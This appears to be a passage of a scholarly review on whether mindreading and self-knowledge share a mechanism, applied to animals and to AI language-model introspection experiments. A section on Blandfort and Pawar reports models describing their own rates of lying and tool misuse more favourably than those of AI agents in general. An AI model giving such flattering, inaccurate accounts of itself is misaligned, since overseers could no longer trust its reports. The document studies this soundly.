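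The correlation in that study was about 0.25, so differences in mindreading account for only about 6% of the differences in metacognition. Nicholson and colleagues reasonably point out that reading an expression and judging one's own accuracy require different skills even if they share a core faculty. But a correlation this weak could also arise because some people are more attentive or better at putting mental states into words. Goldman also expects a correlation, since he thinks mindreading uses introspection.

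Two recent experiments with electrical brain stimulation found no sign of a shared mechanism. In *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, stimulation changed how confident people were overall but had no detectable effect on their mindreading. The two abilities also didn't correlate under sham stimulation. *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* reports that stimulating another frontal area didn't affect mindreading either, and that judging one's own performance and reading minds activated largely different networks. Judging one's performance involves much besides attributing a mental state, so a small shared component might not show up. Still, if knowing one's own mind were only mindreading turned inwards, one would expect more overlap.

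### Schizophrenia

Researchers have looked for the opposite dissociation, poor self-knowledge with intact mindreading, in schizophrenia. Some patients say that an outside force controls their movements or puts thoughts into their heads. In 1996 Chris Frith and Rhiannon Corcoran found that patients with these symptoms did about as well as healthy people on stories that test mindreading. Nichols and Stich took this as evidence that the monitoring mechanism can break down while mindreading stays intact.

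Carruthers replied that these patients may have a problem with the control of action instead. The brain normally predicts the sensations that a movement will produce, which makes the movement feel like one's own. If the prediction fails, the patient's mindreading system receives misleading evidence and may reasonably attribute the movement to someone else. Besides, a patient who complains of an inserted thought usually knows what the thought is but is mistaken about where it came from. Even Nichols and Stich would count that mistake as a failure of reasoning, not of detection.

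### Monkeys that decline hard trials

Animals could provide a clearer dissociation. In a typical experiment, a monkey chooses the longer of two lines or the denser of two patches of dots. It gets a reward if it is right and a delay if it is wrong, but it can also skip to the next trial. Macaques, like chimpanzees and humans, tend to skip the hard trials, while pigeons and capuchin monkeys generally don't. In a related test by Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace, macaques bet on whether they had just chosen correctly, much as the young people did in the gambling task.

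Some comparative psychologists conclude that macaques know when they are uncertain. Nicholson and colleagues say there is no evidence that macaques represent what other monkeys know or believe. If both claims are right, macaques have metacognition without mindreading, which Carruthers's theory doesn't allow. Either a self-first account or one with two separate mechanisms would easily explain this. But the claim about mindreading is open to doubt, because research that Gordon cites suggests that some non-human primates can attribute knowledge to others, though not false beliefs.

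Carruthers accepts that the monkeys are uncertain but denies that they need to know it. He and J. Brendan Ritchie proposed that when a monkey can't easily tell which line is longer, both look like bad choices because neither seems likely to bring a reward, and the monkey feels anxious about choosing either. Skipping the trial is neutral, so it looks better. This is a first-order explanation because the monkey's anxiety is about the lines, not its own mind. Betting can work the same way. An easy choice feels good, and people in a good mood take more risks, so a monkey that has just chosen easily may be drawn to the larger bet.

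Comparative psychologists such as David Smith and colleagues reply that monkeys aren't merely repeating responses that brought rewards. Kornell and colleagues' macaques carried their betting over from visual judgements to a memory task. This transfer is good evidence against simple habit but weaker evidence against Carruthers, because a choice can feel easy or hard in any task. Some researchers also describe self-awareness as a matter of degree, and suggest that monkeys sense their uncertainty without having a concept of it.

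Justin Couchman and colleagues point out that people who do these tasks say they skipped trials because they were unsure. Nicholson and colleagues reply that being unsure can make a person skip a trial whether or not she is aware of it at the time. If someone asks her afterwards why she skipped, she can work out the reason as she would for anyone else. This reply is fair, but it doesn't show that she was unaware of her uncertainty.

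To find out whether people need metacognition for such tasks, Nicholson and colleagues gave their autistic and neurotypical adults a version of the skipping task. In both groups, the trials people skipped were harder than the ones they attempted, and the autistic group chose about as well as the neurotypical group. How well people chose which trials to skip was almost unrelated to their mindreading or to the accuracy of their confidence. If monkeys and people sense their uncertainty in the same way, and people use that sense when they report their confidence, one would expect a stronger relationship.

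But the autistic adults skipped only about four of the 60 trials on average (6%), and the others about eight (13%). Scores based on so few skips are bound to be unreliable, and unreliable scores rarely correlate with anything. The gambling task doesn't have this weakness, because people placed a bet on every trial, yet betting and confidence scores were also unrelated among the young people in the first experiment. Even so, monkeys might use metacognition for a task that people can do without it. Nicholson and colleagues claim only that success doesn't prove metacognition, and they leave open whether other tests could, such as those in which animals look for more information before choosing.

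Carruthers and David Williams later proposed that animals have model-free metacognition. Learning is model-free when an animal learns how good an action is from its results, without representing why it works. Carruthers and Williams suggest that animals can regulate their own thinking in this way, for instance by learning when mental effort is worthwhile. An animal might then respond to signals from its own processing without having any idea that it has a mind. Such regulation is not metacognition in the sense that matters for self-knowledge, so even if it evolved long before mindreading, self-knowledge need not have come first. It could also have supplied some of the feelings, such as ease and effort, that people now interpret when they judge their own confidence.

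A stronger test would require a monkey to use its uncertainty as information about a mind. A macaque could learn from its own attempts that one kind of picture is hard to judge, then watch another monkey choose between pictures of that kind and bet on whether the other monkey will be right. The experimenters would have to keep the first monkey from betting only on how the pictures look to it at that moment. If it succeeded, and macaques that had never attempted the task failed, Carruthers would find it much harder to explain the result as anxiety about the choices.

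## What each account implies for socially competent AI

For AI systems, the question is usually whether a system that predicts people well, including people who are mistaken, also represents itself. This is the reverse of the puzzle about monkeys, which is whether an animal could know something of its own mind while understanding little of other minds. Self-representation here means a representation that attributes states to the system as its own and that the system uses in reasoning or action. The machine need not have beliefs in the full human sense, as long as it stores information about the world and acts on it.

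Social competence and self-representation might go together for two different reasons. Competence may require self-representation, so that no system could predict people well without already having a model of itself. Or a system that has learned to model people may then be able to model itself. In the first case, a company can't build a socially skilled assistant without a self-model. In the second, the company might prevent the assistant from forming a self-model by keeping information about the assistant away from the part that models people.

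### What follows from each account

Only Goldman's account implies that competence requires self-representation, and only when the competence comes from simulation. At the fourth step of his procedure, the simulator introspects a pretend state and recognizes it as, say, a belief. A machine that worked this way would need to classify its own mental states before it could identify anyone else's, so good predictions would be evidence that it already had a self-model. But Goldman allows that people also use general knowledge about minds. If a machine used only that knowledge, its predictions would not be evidence of a self-model. To infer a self-model from good predictions, we would therefore need to know how the machine makes them.

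On Carruthers's theory, a system can read other minds without any prior self-knowledge, and can then apply the same faculty to itself. To do so, it has to include itself among the agents it models and receive evidence about itself. People meet both conditions so reliably that the conditions are easy to overlook, but an engineer could build a module that models only customers and never receives the system's own output. If a machine meets both conditions, its self-knowledge will be interpretive, and it may confabulate as Joe did when he explained why he had left the van.

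Carruthers makes an exception for perceptions and images, which he thinks people can introspect. Langland-Hassan (2009), in *Metacognition without introspection*, argues that Carruthers doesn't need the exception, because the architecture he describes for reading other minds could also handle a person's own perceptions. If so, a machine that met the two conditions would need no additional mechanism to attribute any kind of mental state to itself.

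If we understand our own minds and other minds through one mechanism with two modes of access, a machine that understands other people's beliefs has the concept it needs to think about its own. But it has no direct access to its own beliefs unless somebody builds a private channel to them or training happens to produce one. Without one, it could at best study its own behaviour as an outsider would.

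Neither claim follows from Nichols and Stich's account or from Gordon's. Nichols and Stich think people detect their own attitudes with a monitoring mechanism that is separate from theory of mind. A machine's theory of mind would therefore help it reason about its own states once it had detected them, but wouldn't detect them. On Gordon's account, a person simulates someone else by pretending to be them, without first attributing anything to herself, and reports her own beliefs by considering the world. A machine could simulate others in this way without having learned to put "I believe that" in front of its conclusions.

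| Account | Does competence require self-representation? | Does competence supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with introspection (Goldman) | Yes, if the competence comes from simulation | Not for present attitudes; simulation can reconstruct past ones |
| Mindreading prior (Carruthers) | No | It supplies the means, if the system models itself and gets evidence about itself |
| One mechanism, two modes of access | No | It supplies the concepts but not the access |
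| Two mechanisms (Nichols and Stich) | No | No, though it helps with reasoning about states already detected |
| Simulation without introspection (Gordon) | No | No |

### The moved file

Suppose an AI office assistant and a colleague, Dana, both believe the budget file is in a folder called Drafts. Overnight, somebody moves it to a folder called Final. In the morning the assistant looks in Drafts, doesn't find the file, and then finds it in Final after a search. Dana is travelling and doesn't know the file was moved. When someone asks where Dana will look, the assistant correctly answers "Drafts". The same person then asks where the assistant thought the file was before it searched. This is the sweet-box experiment again, and the correct answer is also "Drafts".

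On Goldman's account, the assistant answers both questions by simulation. For Dana, it imagines having last seen the file in Drafts, sets aside what it now knows, and recognizes the result as a belief. For itself, it does the same with its own situation earlier that morning. It therefore needs a record of what it knew then and the ability to recognize its own beliefs.

Polyscheme, the architecture that Bello and Guarini used, would treat the assistant's earlier self much like another person and replace "Final" with "Drafts". Beliefs become less certain when they carry over into an imagined world of this kind, so the assistant should be less sure of what it used to think than of what it thinks now.

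Gordon's ascent routine would give the answer "Final", so the assistant has to pretend that it is still the start of the morning and answer on that basis.

Nichols and Stich's assistant could answer from memory if its monitoring mechanism produced "I believe that the file is in Drafts" at the time and the assistant stored it. An assistant with a private channel needs a similar memory, because the channel gives access only to its current beliefs. Without that memory, either assistant has to infer the answer.

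An assistant built on Carruthers's account always has to infer where it thought the file was. Its best evidence is probably an activity log showing that it opened Drafts first. If the module that models people never receives the log, the assistant may be right about Dana every time but unable to say anything about its own beliefs. If the log is misleading, the assistant may confabulate. For example, if a backup program running under the assistant's name had opened a folder called Archive just before the search, the assistant might sincerely report that it had thought the file was in Archive.

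A computer could also answer in a way no person can, by looking up its own dated records. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, point out that people can't introspect when they acquired a belief, whereas a personal computer easily keeps track of when its files changed. An assistant with such records could check where it had listed the budget file at nine o'clock and answer "Drafts".

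That answer alone wouldn't show that the assistant was representing itself, since a librarian can read an old catalogue entry without thinking she ever believed it. Suppose, though, that the assistant had told another colleague, Omar, to look in Drafts. If it now works out from the old entry that it misled him and writes to correct the mistake, it is treating the entry as something it had believed and acted on. Because both assistants give the same answer about the file, we can distinguish them only by what they do next.

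### Two systems from 2018

Engineers have built systems that have a limited understanding of other agents but no obvious self-model. Two examples from 2018 are dated, but they are simple enough to show which components produce that understanding.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict the behavior of artificial agents from their movements around a grid. One part summarizes how an agent behaved in earlier episodes, another what it has done in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

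"Machine Theory of Mind" tested ToMnet with a version of the Sally-Anne task. An agent saw the object it wanted, but had to visit a marker before going back for it. When it reached the marker, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, so it missed more distant swaps and set off for the old location. ToMnet could see the whole grid, yet it predicted that agents would react to nearby swaps and that distant ones would mostly leave their behavior unchanged. It did this even when its training had included no swaps.

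Rabinowitz and colleagues comment that ToMnet must have implicitly separated what it knows from what the agent can know. Its predictions do depend on what the agent could see, but it could have learned this as a fact about how agents behave, without representing its own view of the grid as a view. ToMnet doesn't act and has no goals, and because it sees everything, it is never wrong about where an object is. It could in principle learn to answer the question about Dana, but it has no mistaken belief of its own to report. It also meets neither of Carruthers's conditions, so his theory gives no reason to expect self-knowledge from it. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) credits ToMnet with the ability to "understand its own mental state", which none of the 2018 experiments tested.

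Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to state where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those statements, so that it could report beliefs as well as predict moves. They recognized that people's beliefs are rarely available in this form, and suggested that a learner might instead use its own mental states as examples, since it could know some of them through metacognition. This is a self-first proposal about learning, but they didn't build it. They also didn't put ToMnet inside an agent with tasks of its own, which they called an important next step. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses the same design for agents that work in teams, but there too the network models other agents.

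Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had each agent use its own decision-making to work out what another agent wanted. In one of their games, two players collect coins of three colours. Each player has a secret target colour, and both do best by collecting the two target colours and avoiding the third. A player's network works as a function:

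probability of each move = f(positions on the grid, own goal, other player's goal)

To interpret the other player, the player runs the same network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped. If the other player moves left, and the network gives that move a probability of 0.2 when the goal is red and 0.7 when it is blue, the player shifts its guess towards blue. It makes ten such adjustments after each move. During a game it changes only the guess, not the network.

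Across three games, players settled on the right goal in about 60% to 80% of episodes. In the coin game, they collected more coins of the other player's colour than of the useless colour. Players that had learned to directly predict the other's moves were right about half the time, but couldn't tell those two colours apart.

Raileanu and colleagues' agent simulates the other player without the step that Goldman thinks simulation needs. They describe the agent as asking itself what its goal would be if it had acted as the other player did, but the program contains no such question. The agent's own goal is an input that steers its moves, and the agent doesn't have to find out what that goal is or recognize it as a goal. An agent can therefore use itself as a model of another player without representing itself.

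One detail does come close to self-representation. When the network runs from the other player's position, the input for "other player's goal" holds the player's own goal, so the player's simulation represents the player itself as having a goal. But the program simply copies the goal into that input. In a game where neither player's choices depended on the other's goal, the method would still work without that input.

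Goldman could reply that the designers recognized the kind of state for the machine. They decided in advance that the unknown state was a goal and gave it a place in the network, whereas a person who simulates a friend has to tell whether the state she arrives at is a belief, a hope or a fear. This is a fair point about people, and a coin game can't settle it. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to infer a self-model from a machine's social skill, because designers can sort the states in advance for other machines too.

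The method has its own limits, because it assumes that the other player is like oneself. In a game where one player had to hold a door open while the other went through, players could interpret each other only once they had learned both roles.

### Whether theories of people apply to machines

All five accounts are theories of human beings, and a machine may learn to predict people quite differently. In *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs*, Browning and Veit give a reason to expect similarities between human minds and social robots. Social life has largely shaped human minds, and robots that deal with people will face some of the same problems. Browning and Veit think it plausible that such robots will need introspective access to their own mental states to understand the people they meet.

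But similar problems lead to similar mechanisms only if those problems have few solutions. ToMnet solved a very small version of the problem without any access to its own states. Browning and Veit themselves warn that a machine might match human performance on tests of introspection yet work very differently inside. The same is surely true of tests of social understanding.

Kammerer and Frankish treat theories of human introspection as descriptions of possible designs. They use "introspection" broadly, for any process by which a system represents its current mental states in a way that can guide what it is doing, including self-interpretation. Designs can differ in how directly they get their information, how conceptual their results are, and how far the rest of the system can modify them. Nichols and Stich disagree with Carruthers about which design people have, but engineers could build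 both. A care robot would need concepts of mental states close to ours, while machines that deal mainly with one another might classify their states quite differently. Kammerer and Frankish also note that even if chimpanzees have a simple theory of mind, it doesn't follow that they can apply it to themselves. The same is true of a machine with a theory of mind.

The forum post *Introspection in LLMs* defends a more modest kind of transfer. It assumes that introspection means the same thing in humans, animals and AI, even if the implementation differs, so researchers can apply earlier work on humans and animals to language models. This is a good reason to borrow definitions and tests, but not conclusions about what competence requires or provides, because those depend on the implementation.

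Some parts of the human theories apply to machines better than others. Carruthers claims that a general capacity for interpreting agents can also interpret its owner, given suitable evidence, and this hardly depends on how brains work. His further claim that people have no other access to their attitudes rests on what the human mindreading system receives as input. An engineer could connect a machine's mindreading module directly to its memory, so a machine might introspect its beliefs even if no human can. Nichols and Stich's mechanism may suit some machines better than it suits people. It needs beliefs to be stored or marked separately from desires, as they are in a program that keeps them in two labelled databases. In a neural network that spreads both over the same connections, it is again difficult to tell them apart.

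Large language models acquire social competence from text that people wrote, including many descriptions of the writers' own thoughts, so a model can learn how people talk about themselves without learning anything about itself. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give the example of Google's Gemini generating the claim that it had read its poem about elephants aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They also found that Gemini could sometimes infer, from a sentence it had just written, whether the setting that controls the randomness of its output was high or low. They count this as minimal introspection because the setting affected the sentence, which led to the report. This is self-interpretation of the kind Carruthers describes, and it gives no privileged access, since anyone who read the sentence could have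 made the same guess.

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, denies that this is introspection. The sentence would support the same conclusion about any other system that had written it, so the model could be wrong about whose setting it was judging. In genuine introspection, she argues, a person can't be wrong about whose mental state it is. She also doubts that there is a lasting subject for such reports to be about, because separate processes in different data centres may handle successive parts of one conversation. Comșa and Shanahan accept part of this, since one model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written all of it.

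Her standard seems too strict for self-representation. If the office assistant reads in a shared log that "the assistant" opened Drafts and takes this to be about itself, it has attributed something to itself, even though it might have been wrong about which assistant the log meant. But her objection does show that evidence about itself isn't enough for a system that can't tell whom the evidence is about. A person rarely has to ask whose inner speech she is hearing, because she hears only her own. An assistant that learns about itself from shared text has to pick out the parts that are about it, or it may answer the question about the file by reporting another program's mistake.

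## Tests of self-knowledge and other-modeling in language models

A language model can describe itself correctly without introspection. Its training text may have included a description of it, or it may be a typical AI model and simply describe how such models usually behave. To rule this out, researchers train model B on many examples of model A's behaviour, then compare how well A and B predict what A will do.

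privileged-access advantage = A's accuracy about A − B's accuracy about A

Suppose model A correctly predicts 60 of its next 100 answers, while model B, which has learned from thousands of A's earlier answers, correctly predicts 45 of the same 100. A's advantage of 15 percentage points suggests that it has information B couldn't get from outside. If A could only interpret public evidence about itself, we would expect B to predict 60 correctly too.

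A positive result wouldn't refute Carruthers. On his theory, people interpret inner speech and images that nobody else can perceive, so someone who knew her own mind only through interpretation would still do better than an observer. Model A might also beat model B just because it is more capable, so experimenters need to run the test in both directions.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. One question was whether the model would continue "1, 4, 6" with an even or an odd number. Another was what the second character of its reply would be. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers then gave them the real prompt to see what they did.

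At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same examples, and tested them all on new kinds of prompt. They used the same method to test whether a model could predict that it would change its answer when a user challenged it.

| Model being predicted | What was predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy | Advantage (points) |
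|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (Meta) | Features of short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | +16.7 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Features of short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) | +12.8 |
| Llama 70B | Giving way when challenged | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) | −2.0 |

Each model predicted its own short answers better than the other model did, so a difference in ability can't explain the advantage. More data wouldn't have helped much, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model. Without any new practice at predicting itself, GPT-4o made predictions that matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had merely memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

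The models couldn't, however, predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation, working out its answer internally and then reporting the feature it was asked about. That would explain why it fails with long replies, which it can't work out in one step.

If they are right, the result is real but provides little evidence about self-representation. The model continues the sequence, arrives at 2 and answers "even". This closely resembles Gordon's ascent routine, in which a person finds out what she believes by considering the world. GPT-4o predicts GPT-4o better than Llama does because the number it arrives at is the one GPT-4o would give. GPT-4o has information that an observer lacks, but it need not represent that number as its own answer.

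### Comparison with a near-twin

Every model also resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that this alone could give a model an advantage in predicting itself, and that a fair test needs a second model almost identical to the first. They tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random seed used for training.

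They measured each model's grammatical knowledge in two ways. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so they measured how much more probability it gave to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They also asked it questions such as which was the better English sentence. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but they didn't. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The result was the same when the models chose the better continuation of a text, including strings of random words with no correct choice.

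This is a good control, but the questions were about English rather than the model. A model judging whether a sentence is grammatical should think about the sentence, so it might ignore its own probabilities even if it could report them. The models also had no training in self-prediction, which Binder's models needed before they showed any advantage.

Nobody compared Binder's models with nearly identical ones. If a model predicts itself by simulation, a nearly identical model should predict it almost as well, since it would usually continue a number sequence with the same number. Part of the advantage in self-prediction would then come from similarity between the predictor and its target, which also makes simulation a good way to predict other people.

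### Does introspection require an advantage?

Comșa and Shanahan define a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They chose this permissive definition partly because it fits theories that people apply their understanding of others to themselves. Under this definition, they counted Gemini's inference about its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, as introspection.

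In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can say correctly whether he has a fever, and his temperature helped cause his report, but he hasn't introspected. They propose that a system introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

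They then repeated the temperature test with four newer models, asking for a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the actual setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual one. In a second experiment, the models' accuracy about themselves was no better than chance or than their accuracy about one another.

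So these reports would often fail Comșa and Shanahan's definition too, because it requires accuracy. The mistake is similar to that of the shoppers who said they chose stockings for the knit. The model usually wrote a crazy sentence because it had been told to, though a high temperature would also have been a plausible reason.

Whether a model has an advantage over other models in reporting on itself matters more than the disagreement about the word. A company learns little from a model's self-report if another model could have made the same report from the same text. But someone who wants to know whether models interpret themselves as they interpret others should be interested both in reports that another model could have made and in reports that it couldn't.

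### Planting a concept

An experimenter can also create an internal state in a model and test whether the model reports it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for "dust", Lindsey asked a model to talk about dust, recorded the activations, and subtracted their average for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

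At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. False alarms matter because a model that always answered "yes" would detect every injection. None of the publicly released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, but some versions trained to avoid refusing requests gave many. Models that had only learned to predict text did no better than chance overall.

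Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from seeing the word in its own reply. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. The experiment included no second model, but an observer who saw only the question couldn't have known about the injection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), two of the researchers who proposed the stricter definition, accept the result as a demonstration of privileged access.

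A model may, however, detect that something unusual has happened without identifying it. Opus 4.1 also reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials with random patterns, and the words it named followed no obvious pattern. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a study by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues in which models recognized random noise added to their activations. Such detection is rather like Gopnik's "Cartesian buzz", a sense of inner activity that doesn't reveal what one is thinking. A model may also name the right concept without detecting it, because injecting a pattern for "dust" makes the model more likely to output the word "dust".

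Even the successful trials don't bear directly on the dispute about attitudes. An injected concept is more like a word or image in someone's mind than a belief or decision, and Carruthers accepts that people can introspect words and images.

It is also unclear how much the artificial case reveals about ordinary processing. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found only moderate overlap between the components that detect such anomalies and those that help a model report signals that arise naturally within it. The paper takes no position on whether models have privileged access without special training, but suggests testing this by training a separate model to predict the first model's reports.

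### Mistakes about intentions

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the human studies of confabulation. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the word appeared, it called the word intentional.

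Wegner and Wheatley found something similar in people, who were more likely to say they had meant to stop at an object if they had heard its name just beforehand. In both cases, a concept activated at the right moment seems to have served as evidence of an intention. This fits Carruthers's view, because the model apparently relied on information that no reader of the conversation had, and still drew a false conclusion. A defender of introspection could reply that the injection gave the model something like an intention to say "bread", which it then reported correctly.

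Lindsey also warns that models can misdescribe how they calculate, and that they may invent much of what they add about an injected thought, such as how it feels. Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud is a clearer case of invention. Such claims look like human confabulation, but the model could be imitating the way people explain themselves without trying to interpret itself.

### A self-model or a theory of AI assistants

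*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduced Introspect-Bench, a set of four tests that need no special training. A model had to predict a particular word of its next reply, and which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. It also had to identify which of five versions of a question had led to one of its replies, and write clues from which a fresh copy of itself could guess a secret word.

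Ten models scored between 38% and 60% at predicting the word, and between 36% and 61% at identifying the question, where guessing would give 20%. Every score on the clues was above 90%, so they were too easy to show differences between the models. Overall, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02). But there was no very similar model for comparison, so similarity between predictor and target could again explain the difference.

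On the ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2's answers were closer to the choices it made after reasoning when it was asked to predict those choices than when it was asked to choose at once. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to its own later decisions. But they also suggest that asking a model to predict its own choice leads it to consider the dilemma more broadly. If so, asking what a careful adviser would choose might bring its answers just as close to the choices it makes after reasoning.

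*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) included that kind of control. The study covered twelve model versions and nine sets of tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Each model predicted how often it would show a given behaviour in different situations, and was also asked to make the same prediction about "capable AI agents in general".

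| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answers about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |

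Blandfort and Pawar found that models' answers about themselves matched their own behaviour hardly better than they matched the behaviour of other models (0.27 against 0.25). This was so even though the models behaved very differently from one another on some of the tests, which gave each model something distinctive to describe. Larger and newer models were no better at describing their own behaviour, though the results don't rule out a small improvement.

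Giving a model its own past results improved its predictions, but another model given the same results predicted better. The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On tests of harmful behaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

The models apparently have a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves, with a favourable bias. This is close to what Ryle and Gopnik thought people do. The models don't seem to have even the extra evidence that Carruthers thinks people use.

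Blandfort and Pawar offer a good explanation of why Binder's results were different. A model can work out its answer to one prompt in a single step, so it can report that answer. How often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations isn't represented in any one step. Nichols and Stich would expect a similar difference, because they think people detect their current states directly but use general knowledge to predict their own behaviour. The weak results are therefore evidence against a model's detailed knowledge of its own tendencies, and only indirectly against its access to its current states.

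Training could supply some of that knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, and the models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour they were trained on. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

### How well models read other minds

Models do much better on tests about other people, although the classic tests have become too familiar to be informative. Getachew and Saparov (2025) found in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* that GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 always answered a Sally-Anne story correctly but scored 75% and 87%, respectively, on randomly generated stories of the same length.

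A version of the study with 2026 results used 100-event stories about people moving between rooms, with questions such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-4 differed by only nine percentage points. Every model did worse on these questions than on matched questions about where Alice had actually gone. But the matched questions specified which event to look for, which was what Alice did when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her. They may have been easier for that reason rather than because they left out beliefs.

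In 2024 Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang reported that they could decode "beliefs of self and others" separately from a language model's activations. This suggests that a model can represent what is true in a story separately from what a character believes. Calling the former a belief of "self" is generous, though, because a model can represent where a toy is without representing that it believes the toy is there.

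*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes models' success on the task to a general ability to detect divergence. Such a mechanism could detect an outdated photograph as easily as Sally's outdated belief. If models pass this way, they may have no special faculty for understanding minds that they could apply to themselves.

### Both abilities in the same models

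Few studies measure self-knowledge and mindreading together. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) covers them in separate sections. The most relevant experiment is in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* by Ackerman (2026), who knew of no earlier research that directly examined the gap between the two.

Ackerman tested 28 models in a team game based on a text about people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers. One player must then say what is in a certain container, and a correct answer wins a point. Before that, the model can tell another player something or ask a question, each for a half-point penalty, or do nothing. It should tell its teammate what is in the container only if the teammate has missed a change. If the model itself has to answer, it should ask the teammate only if its own character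 left while others were still in the room.

Without written reasoning, the newest models matched human players at judging what their teammate knew, but none did much better than chance at judging what they themselves knew. Scores on the questions about self didn't correlate with scores on any of the other questions. Ackerman then gave some of the more capable models two easier versions of the test.

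| Average score without written reasoning | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action in the game | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| Answering a direct question about who knows what | 61.5% | 95.0% |
| Choosing an action, given a list of what each player knows or believes | 91.9% | 98.1% |

The same models correctly identified the content of a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time. Taken at face value, this is mindreading without self-knowledge, the dissociation that researchers have looked for in schizophrenia. It would mean that, in these models, skill at reading other minds neither requires self-knowledge nor automatically produces it.

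However, the two kinds of question weren't equally hard. When the teammate had missed a change, the text described that change. Once the model's own character had left the room, the text reported only who came and went, so the model had to realize that the objects inside might have changed without its knowledge. Ackerman notes that children seem to manage something similar only after age five. A fairer comparison would have the teammate and the model's character leave together while an opponent stays behind, and then ask whether the teammate knows what is in the bag. If models also failed that question, it would suggest that they struggle to reason about unseen events, rather than about themselves in particular.

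Written reasoning greatly improved the models' performance. With it, several models reached human level on the questions about their own knowledge, and the best were nearly perfect on every task. They did better when they referred to themselves as "I" rather than "you" in their reasoning. Perhaps "I" helps a model apply the rules of the game to its own character, although heavy use of "I" was associated with the model repeatedly insisting that it knew the answer.

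Ackerman also made the stories harder. Adding changes in what people knew or believed lowered scores on questions about others, while adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect on models that answered without reasoning. In models that reasoned in writing, the belief changes did not lower scores on questions about the models' own knowledge. This hints that these models answer the two kinds of question differently, but they could also use a single mechanism that works better for one kind than the other.

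### The experiment still needed

Training one ability and testing the other would be more informative, but no study seems to have done this. Researchers could train some copies of a model to predict what other agents believe and do, some to predict their own answers, and some on an equally hard task that doesn't involve minds, such as finding the errors in an old map. They could then test every copy on matched questions about itself and others, using nearly identical models to measure any advantage from privileged access.

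If Carruthers's theory describes these models, practice with other agents should also make their self-reports more accurate, provided they receive evidence about themselves. On Goldman's account, practice at identifying their own states should improve their predictions of others, especially of models like themselves. Nichols and Stich would expect practice with others to help a model predict whether it will give in to a user, but not to help it detect an injected concept. If a model uses one mechanism to understand both itself and others, but has a different mode of access to each, such practice could improve the concepts it uses to describe itself without giving it new access to its own states.

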